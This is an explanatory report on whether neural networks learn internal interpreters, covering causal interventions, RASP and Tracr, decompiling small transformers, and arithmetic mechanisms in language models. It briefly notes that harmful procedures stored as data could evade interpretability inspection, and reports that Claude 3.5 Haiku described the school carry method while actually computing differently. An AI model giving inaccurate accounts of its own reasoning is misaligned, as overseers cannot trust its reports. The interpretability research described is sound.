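# Do neural networks learn internal interpreters that run their own learned programs?

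## What it would mean for a network to contain an interpreter

In computing, an interpreter is a program that runs other programs. The Python interpreter, for example, reads a file of instructions and carries them out. A different file produces different behaviour without any change to the interpreter. The adding circuit in a pocket calculator, by contrast, can only add, whatever input it receives.

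Neural networks learn thousands of tasks from data, without anyone writing the mechanisms. Training may produce a separate circuit for each task, like the adding circuit. It may also produce something closer to Python, a general mechanism that carries out stored descriptions of tasks. The difference matters to people who inspect networks for dangerous behaviour, because a harmful procedure stored as data might have no circuit of its own for them to find.

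### Transformers and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes again for each input.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. At every token position it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which every layer reads from and adds its result to. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and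 an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can draw on, then copies information mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

Most of these components have no obvious function, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies one small behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences of this type. The paper traces most of this behaviour to 26 heads. One group detects that "John" has appeared twice, another reduces later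 heads' attention to the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. A set of components that accounts for a given behaviour, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

A component can carry information that nothing downstream uses, so to establish a claim like that, researchers have to change activations as well as observe them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for non-experts, gives a simple example. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter runs a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saves the activation at the token "Tower" in layer 20. The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum sentence, replacing one activation in the same layer with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual, and the model now predicts "Paris". The saved activation was therefore sufficient,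 in that setting, to switch the answer.

The other common intervention is the knockout. Wang and colleagues knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom. Knocking out everything except the circuit tests whether the circuit can do the job alone, while knocking out the circuit tests whether the model needs it. The two results can disagree because components elsewhere may compensate for the loss, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over the copying of names only when the regular heads are knocked out.

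### The definition, and a machine with three operations

Write *p* for a program and *x* for an input. An interpreter is a fixed mechanism *U* such that

U(p, x) = the output of program p on input x

for many programs *p*, including new ones. "Fixed" means that *U* stays the same when *p* changes. A program, correspondingly, is a description of a computation that one can store, copy or replace without altering *U*. A fixed circuit has only the *x*: it computes one function, and no change of data will give it another.

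A toy machine illustrates the contrast. It works on the numbers 0 to 7, and counting wraps round, so 7 plus one is 0. It has three operations: add one, double, and negate (negating 3 gives 5, because 3 and 5 sum to 8, which wraps to 0). A program is a list of *n* operations. The program "double, add one" takes 3 to 6 and then to 7. In the other order, "add one, double" takes 3 to 4 and then to 0.

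A network with a separate circuit for every program needs 3^n circuits for lists of n instructions, which is 9 for lists of two and 59,049 for lists of ten. An interpreter needs three operation circuits, somewhere to keep the current number, and a way to fetch the next instruction. In a transformer, an attention head could fetch the instruction, using a query that encodes the step number and keys that encode each instruction's place in the list. An MLP could then apply the operation.

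The interpreter needs fewer circuits but more time, because it takes *n* steps. An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once per token, so to carry out ten steps it needs either ten successive groups of layers, each with its own copy of the three operation circuits, or a way to reuse the same layers. The first option takes thirty circuits, still far fewer than 59,049. For the second, the model can write its intermediate results out as text, or, in a looped transformer, pass the data through the same layers repeatedly.

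The figure of 59,049 slightly overstates what the interpreter must do. Every list of these operations amounts to multiplying by some number *a* and adding some number *b*, and only 48 such pairs can arise. A network could therefore reduce the list to its pair first ("double, add one" becomes *a* = 2, *b* = 1) and then apply that pair to the input in one step. Merging neighbouring instructions two at a time would take about four rounds for a list of ten. This network satisfies the definition because one fixed mechanism handles every list, even though it never produces the intermediate value 6 when turning 3 into 7. Programs in richer languages are harder to reduce this way, but the example shows that "contains an interpreter" leaves open how the interpreter works.

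Two looser uses of the word "program" would make the question trivial. On the first, which Robert Cummins defended, executing a program just means following the steps it describes. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, objected that even the simplest single-purpose machine would then execute a program, making it hard to explain why programmable machines can do so much more. In the toy case, a circuit wired to double and then add one follows the steps "double, add one", but it contains no list of instructions that anyone could swap for another.

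The second loose use treats the whole network as the program. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the processor or interpreter that runs it. The analogy is useful for reverse engineering, but it holds for every network, including one with 59,049 separate circuits. In this report, an interpreter must be inside the trained network and read the program it runs.

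Transformers are a plausible place to look for an interpreter. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) argues that transformers normally use results computed from the current input as weights for the transformations that follow, so the data already helps determine what computation takes place. This still falls short of an interpreter. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", for example, the prompt determines which name the heads copy, but the circuit always performs the same task.

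### Where the program sits

A network could hold a program in its context, in its activations or in its weights, and each location makes for a different claim.

If the prompt spells out the instructions, as in "double, add one: 3", the program is already in the context and the network has to supply only *U*. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports a transformer trained to do this for programs in MicroPy, a small language.

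Suppose instead that the prompt gives only examples (1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 5, 3 becomes 7), and the network has to work out what 4 becomes without being told the rule. It might form an internal vector that stands for "double, then add one", which a shared mechanism then applies to 4 to get 1 (9, wrapped round). The program would then be in the activations. Engineers can also arrange this by hand. In *Loom* (2026), a computer built out of neural-network operations, the programs are stored in the changing state, and the weights are the same for all of them.

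The third case uses a name that the network saw in training. Suppose the made-up word "blip" appeared there many times, always meaning "double, then add one", and the prompt is just "blip 3". The network may have a dedicated blip circuit, or its weights may store the instructions under that name, with a general mechanism that looks them up and runs them. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of the second kind, in which one part of the network writes an encoded program from the weights into the context and a fixed machine decodes and executes it.

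Only the third case is the full claim that a network runs programs it has learned. The user wrote the program if it is in the context, while a program in the activations is one the network inferred from the prompt and may not retain afterward. The full claim requires that training produced both the mechanism and the programs and kept them separate, so that one could replace the list for "blip" without changing the mechanism that also runs the other programs. A learned program still has to reach *U* before *U* can carry it out, so its representation must appear in the activations or the text at the moment of use, where experimenters can intervene on it.

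### Three tests

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. For lists of ten there are 472,392 combinations of program and input (59,049 times 8), and a big enough lookup table and the shortcut network both give the same answer as an interpreter on every one. Telling them apart requires evidence about the network's internals, and three tests for this recur in the cases that follow.

One test is whether the same components serve many programs. If the toy network has a single doubling circuit, or one copy per step, then knocking out all of its doubling machinery should impair performance on the 58,025 ten-step lists that contain "double" and spare the 1,024 that do not. If the network has a separate circuit for each list, knocking out one circuit should impair performance on only one list. The test can give false positives, because unrelated tasks share some components (they all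 need to output a token), and false negatives, because backup components can hide the damage.

The swap test replaces the program's representation and checks whether the computation changes as predicted, since a change in the output alone would prove little. Suppose a network does arithmetic modulo 8. In one run, it applies "double, add one" to 3 and outputs 7. In another, it applies "negate, double" to 2 and outputs 4. The experimenter then replaces the first run's internal representation of "double" with the second run's representation of "negate". An interpreter should now negate 3 to get 5, add one, and output 6, which differs from both original answers.

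What the test swaps also matters. Swapping at the first layer is the same as editing the prompt, so any network that gets its sums right would pass. Swapping the representation of a whole program is a better test but not decisive, because a network with separate circuits could have an internal selector, and the swap would just change its setting. Swapping one instruction inside the list is harder for such a network to pass, since a selector with one setting per list has no part that corresponds to the first instruction. Swapping the running number can distinguish a step-by-step interpreter from the shortcut, which has no running number to replace. If the 6 after the first step is replaced with a 2, the step-by-step interpreter should output 3.

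The last test is whether the network correctly runs new programs built from known instructions. Researchers can withhold some lists from training, or train on lists of up to five instructions and test on lists of ten. A network with one circuit per list would have no circuit for the new lists. But the toy machine shows how this test can mislead. Its many lists compute at most 48 different functions, so a withheld list nearly always computes the same function as one in the training set. Held-out programs are good evidence only if they differ from the training programs in what they compute as well as in how they are written.

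### Why a pass can still mislead

The swap test has a formal basis. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and answered with a condition on interventions:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the proposed program, and τ translates the network's states into the program's variables. An intervention *i* on the network has a matching intervention ω(*i*) on the program. Running the network under *i* and then translating its state with τ must give the same result as running the program under ω(*i*).

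Whether a network counts as containing an interpreter depends heavily on which translations τ we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. A complicated enough translation can supply structure that the network lacks. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, which could be wrong. It also helps to fit the translation on some programs and test it on others.

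Several explanations can meet even strict criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Starting from the algorithm did not narrow the choice, because both candidate algorithms they tried passed the swap test perfectly, in 159 different placements between them. These were toy networks, and nobody can run such an enumeration on a language model. However, the number of valid explanations fell as they trained a network on more functions at once, up to four, after which the trend was no longer significant. That is encouraging for finding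 interpreters, because an interpreter has to account for many programs with one mechanism, which is a much tighter constraint than a single XOR.

Trained networks rarely pass or fail cleanly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual measure, the proportion of swaps whose effect matches the prediction, and a score of 90% is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure. The "many programs" in the definition has no sharp threshold either. *Physical Programmability*, an article in the philosophy of computing, treats programmability as the degree to which one can reconfigure a machine's operations in a controlled way. A network might run any list of up to four instructions but fail at five. It might also use dedicated circuits for a few very common lists and a general mechanism for the rest, in which case it would interpret some programs and not others.

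## Small transformers that can be read back as fixed programs

A network trained on a single task, such as sorting a list, has no obvious need for an interpreter. But researchers can now rewrite some of these networks as a few lines of code, which shows what a learned algorithm looks like inside a transformer. This helps them judge whether a larger network contains more than fixed algorithms.

### A programming language for transformers

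Writing a transformer's computation as code requires a language whose operations a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length.

An elementwise operation, which corresponds to an MLP, computes each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position, for instance by adding 1 to every number. Two operations, *select* and *aggregate*, work together to move information between positions. Select compares every position's key with every position's query and marks the pairs that meet some condition, such as being equal. For each query position, aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head, with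 the marks as its attention pattern and the average as its output.

Here is a short program that finds the most frequent character in a string:

```
same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count  = selector_width(same)
more   = select(count, count, >)
rivals = selector_width(more)
answer = tokens if rivals == 0 else "-"
```

In the string "banana", `same` marks all three a's at each "a". The function `selector_width` counts the marks at each position, so `count` is 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3. Then `more` marks the positions whose count is higher than the current one. The "b" has five such positions, each "n" has three and each "a" has none, so `rivals` is 5, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0. The last line keeps the characters where `rivals` is 0 and replaces the rest with "-", which gives "-a-a-a".

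An attention head can only average, so it has to count indirectly. Suppose the input begins with a start marker, and every position selects that marker along with the tokens to be counted. The head then averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. If the input contains three a's, the head at an "a" averages one 1 and three 0s to get 1/4, which an MLP can convert to 3.

The program needs two layers with one head each, because the first layer must compute the counts before the second can compare them. A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on the size of transformer a task requires. Like a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, a RASP program cannot repeat a step a number of times that depends on the input.

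A RASP program proves that a transformer could do a task in a certain way, but training may find another way. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the sizes the programs implied. The best networks scored above 99.5% on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth, but their attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task. For sorting, the program used two layers, but networks with one layer did about as well. Their attention was nearly uniform, and they seem to have counted how often each possible token occurred and worked out the sorted list from the counts, which is feasible with a small alphabet. When Weiss and colleagues added a training signal for the attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, including sorting, the networks learned the intended patterns and scored above 99%.

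### Compiling programs into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out which heads and layers a program needs, but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. Their main example is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On "xacx" it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

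1. It traces the program into a graph. The tokens feed a variable *is_x*, which is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. The positions feed a selector that marks everything up to the current position. Both feed the output.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are.
3. It translates each operation separately. The *is_x* test becomes a small MLP, and the select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, with the selector in the query and key weights and the averaging in the weights that copy information.
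4. It assigns these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It lays out the residual stream and reserves separate dimensions for each variable.
6. It fills in the weight matrices of a standard transformer, though one without layer normalization (a rescaling step that most transformers use).

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds the answer. One MLP and one attention head perform all the computation.

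The usual alternative to an interpreter is a compiler, which translates source code once, in advance, into a program that runs without the source code. Tracr is a compiler, so the networks it produces contain no RASP code and nothing that could read any. Each network is a fixed circuit by construction, even though a person wrote it as a program.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr mainly to test interpretability tools. Normally nobody knows the right explanation of a network to compare a tool's explanation with, but for a compiled network it is the source code. Conmy and colleagues, for example, used Tracr models to check an automatic method for finding circuits.

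Lindner and colleagues call these tests a minimum bar, because a tool that fails on a compiled network has a real problem, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network, whose weights are much less tidy. They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent, the usual method of training networks through small corrections, to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program's residual stream could be cut from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate results no longer matched the original's. It seems to have switched to storing each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using a separate slot for each possible position. Even this light training changed the variables, so the source code no longer described them exactly.

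Two later projects looked for a middle ground by constraining networks during training so that researchers would know how they work. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains modified transformers that can be converted directly into code. *InterpBench* (2024) offers networks trained to follow a known circuit, with weights closer to those of ordinary models.

### Decompiling ordinary networks

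Recovering a program from a transformer's weights is harder when the network was trained than when it was compiled from code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) worked with compiled networks, which are certain to contain a tidy program, in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from small, ordinarily trained transformers with the GPT-2 design in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

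Researchers had a theoretical reason to expect to find programs in these transformers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer will generalize to inputs longer than any seen in training if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP, solves the task. This ability is called length generalization. Later work also linked it to C-RASP, a dialect limited to counts and yes-or-no values. If networks generalize because they have learned the short program, it should be possible to find that program in their weights.

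Huang and colleagues trained networks of one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule, such as balanced brackets nested at most four deep).

Their method begins by rewriting the entire network in a new dialect, D-RASP, without simplifying anything. D-RASP replaces the yes-or-no marks of the original select with numerical scores, and it converts the scores into attention weights just as a transformer does. At the input, the residual stream at position *i* is

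E tᵢ + P pᵢ

where tᵢ has a 1 in the entry for the token at position *i* and 0 everywhere else, pᵢ does the same for the position, and *E* and *P* are learned matrices. With query weights *Q* and key weights *K*, the score between positions *i* and *j* is

(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tⱼ + P pⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them is tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tⱼ, where the matrix in brackets is a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. Unlike *Q* and *K*, this table is human-readable. The other terms give similar tables for token to position, position to token, and position to position. Each table becomes one select line.

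Later layers work the same way. Each head's output is a sum of parts, and one can trace each part back through a path of heads to the tokens, the positions or the output of an MLP. But the number of paths multiplies with every layer. A network with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines of code, one with one layer and four heads becomes 56, and one with four layers of four heads each becomes 16,201,616.

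Layer normalization complicates the translation because it divides the residual stream by a measure of the spread of its entries. Each part of the sum then affects the scale of all the others, so the parts can no longer be treated separately. The translation is exact only under what Huang and colleagues call the linear layer norm assumption, which is that replacing the divisor with a constant leaves the network's behaviour practically unchanged. This assumption has to be tested by experiment, and most failures occurred at this step.

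A program of 16 million lines is too long to be a useful explanation, so Huang and colleagues shortened it. They used causal intervention, much like the knockouts that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. Every connection has a gate, and closing the gate replaces the information passing through with a constant. Huang and colleagues trained the gates to leave as few connections open as possible while keeping the output close to the original. They pruned large groups of connections first and split up only the groups that remained, so they never had to write out all 16 million lines.

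Finally, they tried to replace the surviving tables and MLPs with named operations from a library, such as "key equals query". This worked for 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from plots of their numbers, so only the extraction is fully automatic.

Programs were judged by whether they agreed with the network, even when the network was wrong. An input matched only if the program and the network made the same prediction at every position that counted in training, and at least 90% of inputs had to match. Huang and colleagues applied this threshold to the pruned program, before substituting named operations. In at least two cases, the substitution lowered the match rate below 90%, to 86% for a counting program and 80% for one that solves three interleaved majority votes. The average over all the decompiled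 models was still 95%.

### Which networks have a short program

Networks generalized to longer inputs on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and Huang and colleagues decompiled a network into a program for each of the eight. They recovered no program for the other three tasks, which were binary addition, parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) and copying strings with repeated symbols. Networks also generalized on 14 of the 17 formal languages. Decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the remaining three languages.

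The most striking reduction was for the task of finding the most frequent character, where the 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages the token vectors seen so far, which gives each character's share of the input. The second uses these shares as scores and ignores special markers, and the third converts the scores to probabilities. For the string "obro", with a start marker before it and a separator after it, "o" makes up 2/6 of the input and every other token 1/6, so "o" scores highest. The "banana" program above needed two rounds of attention, but this one needs only one because a D-RASP variable can hold the whole table of frequencies at a single position.

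Length generalization did not always predict whether a network could be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random seed. On the interleaved majority task, they decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalized. On a harder copying task, all ten generalized, but they decompiled only seven. Bakalova (2026), in a summary of the study for general readers, wrote more categorically that models that do not length-generalize "cannot be decompiled".

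The choice of test lengths could also produce a link by itself. The program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, but a network that breaks down beyond 50 may behave erratically there, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. The other three did not, and replacing their layer normalization with a constant still ruined the match almost completely. The test lengths therefore explain some of the link, but not all. Some networks give correct answers by a method that this procedure cannot reduce to a short program, perhaps a collection of heuristics like those found in networks that do arithmetic.

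The five failures among the networks that generalized on formal languages need a different explanation. All five networks depended on real layer normalization. One recognized balanced brackets nested up to three deep, although decompilation succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Depth three is unlikely to be the only one without a simple algorithm, so this failure probably reflects a limit of the method. Another network was trained on a language of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP cannot express this language, yet the network was perfect on strings of up to 150 tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy.

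Overall, the results support the conjecture as a strong tendency. They also show that the networks' internal steps often follow a short program, which could not be determined from accuracy on long inputs.

### How the copying program works

One network learned to copy a list with no repeated tokens. Given a start marker, the list and a separator, it must output the list followed by an end marker. The network has two layers with one head each, and the program extracted from it has seven lines.

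The head in the first layer attends from each position to the one just before it and records the token there. Suppose the list is 1, 3, 4, 2 and the network has already output 1 and 3:

| Token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded previous token | – | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 |

The head in the second layer uses the current token as its query and the recorded tokens as its keys. The current token is 3, and the only position with a recorded 3 holds 4, so the head copies that 4 and the network outputs it. In the next step the current token is 4, so the head matches it to the position that holds 2.

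The program handles the beginning and end as special cases. At the separator, the query matches a recorded start marker, which leads to the first item of the list. After the final 2, the match is the separator. The lookup gives special markers no score, so a small constant preference for the end marker determines the output.

This pair of steps is called an induction head, and other researchers had already found it in real language models. The list must not contain repeats because the program could then find more than one match. In 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, the token 3 comes before both 4 and 2, so the lookup would return a mixture of the two. For lists that repeat tokens but not pairs of neighbours, Huang and colleagues extracted a longer program that matches on the last two tokens. When there are only two symbols and repetition is unrestricted, no fixed number of preceding tokens is always enough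 to determine the next one, and no network generalized on that task.

The decompiled network sorts differently from the hand-written RASP program that Lindner and colleagues compiled. That program counts how many numbers are smaller than each item to find its place in the sorted list, then moves every item into place at once. The decompiled network writes its answer one number at a time. At each step, its head attends most to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, and an MLP picks the number that received the most attention. When no larger number remains, attention spreads out over the input, and the MLP responds by ending the list. This is a reasonable algorithm for a network that produces one token at a time, but someone who assumed the textbook solution would have looked for the wrong mechanism.

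### Programs compared with circuits

Interpretability research usually produces circuits, but Huang and colleagues argue that a program describes an algorithm better. Researchers usually find a circuit using inputs that share one template and one length. For instance, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for sentences with "Mary" and "John" describes how GPT-2 small handles sentences of a particular form, but it does not directly give a rule for other forms.

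In the copying task, the next token could be anywhere in the list. A circuit that distinguishes positions would have to connect the output to every position, and a list of a different length would need a different circuit. The program covers every case with one line that matches the current token against the recorded ones. It also specifies what each component computes, whereas a circuit only shows which components matter.

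Another advantage is that the code leaves out where in the network the algorithm is located. In the repeat runs, all ten networks trained to find the most frequent character could be decompiled. Pruning left seven different circuits among them, but all ten reduced to a single program because they had the same algorithm in different places. Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits can explain one behaviour equally well, and at least some of that variety disappears in a description that ignores location.

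None of this yet extends to language models. In slides on the work, Huang and colleagues say that a language model as a whole probably has no short RASP program, because a faithful program would have to include all the grammar, facts about the world and vast number of tasks covered by the model's training data. They think short subprograms for particular tasks are plausible, and the induction heads in real models are some evidence for this, but they have not tested the idea. Decompiling part of a large model would also require deciding where that part begins and ends, which isn't necessary for a network with only one task.

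### One program in each network

An interpreter takes both a program and an input, but the decompiled networks take only an input. The copying network receives a list with no instruction for what to do with it, so someone would have to change its weights to make it copy backwards. Huang and colleagues trained separate networks for backward copying and extracted a separate program.

The extracted code is a program in the full sense when it is in a researcher's text file, because the researcher can edit a line and run it again. Inside the network, the same algorithm is a fixed circuit. The rule "attend to the previous position" exists only as the weights of a particular head, and no other component reads a description of it. The results are good evidence that training can produce compact algorithms that work on inputs three times longer than those in the training data, but not that it produces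 interpreters.

These results are not evidence against interpreters either. An interpreter is itself a program, so decompilation could in principle uncover one. For the toy machine that adds, doubles and negates, the extracted code would include a select line that fetches the next instruction and an elementwise operation that applies it. None of the 28 tasks in the study needed an interpreter, since each required the same function on every input. A network trained on programs in MicroPy, where the function changes from one prompt to the next, would be a much better place to look for one.

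## Arithmetic done by many small rules

A network can also perform a task with many partial rules, none of which is a general procedure. This is the main alternative to the idea that networks contain interpreters. The best evidence for this alternative comes from arithmetic. Addition is a good test case because it has a short, exact procedure that people have explained in writing many times. If language models do not learn even that procedure, they may seem unlikely to learn a general mechanism for running procedures.

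### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in which every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers.

Nikankin and colleagues identified the components that mattered by swapping in activations from a different prompt, one component at a time. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onward compute the answer. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance.

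They then repeated the test on single neurons. A neuron in an MLP responds to some pattern in the input, and its activation determines how strongly the MLP adds a particular vector to the residual stream. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Most of them followed simple rules:

| Type of rule | The neuron responds when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | a number lies in some interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
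| Modulo | a number leaves a certain remainder | the first number is even |
| Pattern | a number has certain digits | the tens digit of the result is 5 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | in subtraction, the neuron promotes "0" |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of a few unrelated values | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. The threshold is fairly lenient, and people chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, so the figure doesn't mean the rules describe 91% of what these neurons do.

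Here is how such rules could add 182 and 72. Llama3-8B has a neuron in layer 17 that responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both of these do. Later layers can use this information, because two remainders of 2 give a sum with a remainder of 4. A neuron in layer 31 responds to sums in roughly this range and raises the scores of 250 to 259. Suppose another rule favours even answers because both inputs are even:

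| Candidate | In the 250s | Remainder 4 | Even | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 254 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 259 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 252 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 244 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 255 | yes | no | no | 1 |

Only 254 satisfies all three rules, though each rule alone also allows other numbers. In the real model, many more rules contribute, with unequal weights.

If answers come from votes like these, removing one rule should lower accuracy but not eliminate it. Knocking out all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered from 95% by an average of 29 points, and had less effect on other prompts. Accuracy fell much more when neurons from several of the rules that applied to a prompt were knocked out. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

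The errors also seem to come more from weak combined support for the correct answer than from a failed step in a procedure. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. When it is wrong, more rules apply on average than when it is right, but together they push slightly less toward the correct answer. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reached a similar view of multiplication by studying how models learn it. The models first learn easy shortcuts that depend on few input tokens, then more complex ones.

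### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model in which more interpretable units, called features, replace the MLP neurons, and traced which features influence which others on a given prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One uses approximate values to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and has a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens, as the school method does. The approximate path supplies the tens digit instead, and it can be off by a few units without changing the answer. When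 the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carry.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, because adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. The model uses the same piece of addition for very different purposes. These are selected cases, though, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried.

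### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a single compact algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, so two of their models were the same as Nikankin and colleagues'. They found that the residual stream represents a number *a* approximately as

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

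where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial with *T* marks. On the ten-mark dial, 36 and 46 both point at 6. To add 59, the network turns the dial nine marks further, past 0 and on to 5. The two-mark dial shows whether the sum is odd or even, while the 100-mark dial and the plain *a* term give its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

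They tested the representation by replacing real activations with the fitted formula's output. At the best layer, restoring the real activation for the first number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and using the formula's output instead raised it by 7.21. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

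The identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b would account for the turning, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use, especially Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

The two accounts can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to every fifth number follows a "modulo 5" rule in one account and reads a dial with five marks in the other.

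### How the picture looks in 2026

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed how the two descriptions fit together in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked a question such as what month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary dials and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't use a dial with twelve marks, which would be the obvious method. When the researchers copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the sum from the August question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114.

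They traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group's combined output indicates the sum modulo its period. Zeroing the 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Although one of these neurons looks like a heuristic in isolation, the whole set looks much more like an adder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this addition as several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together determine the answer.

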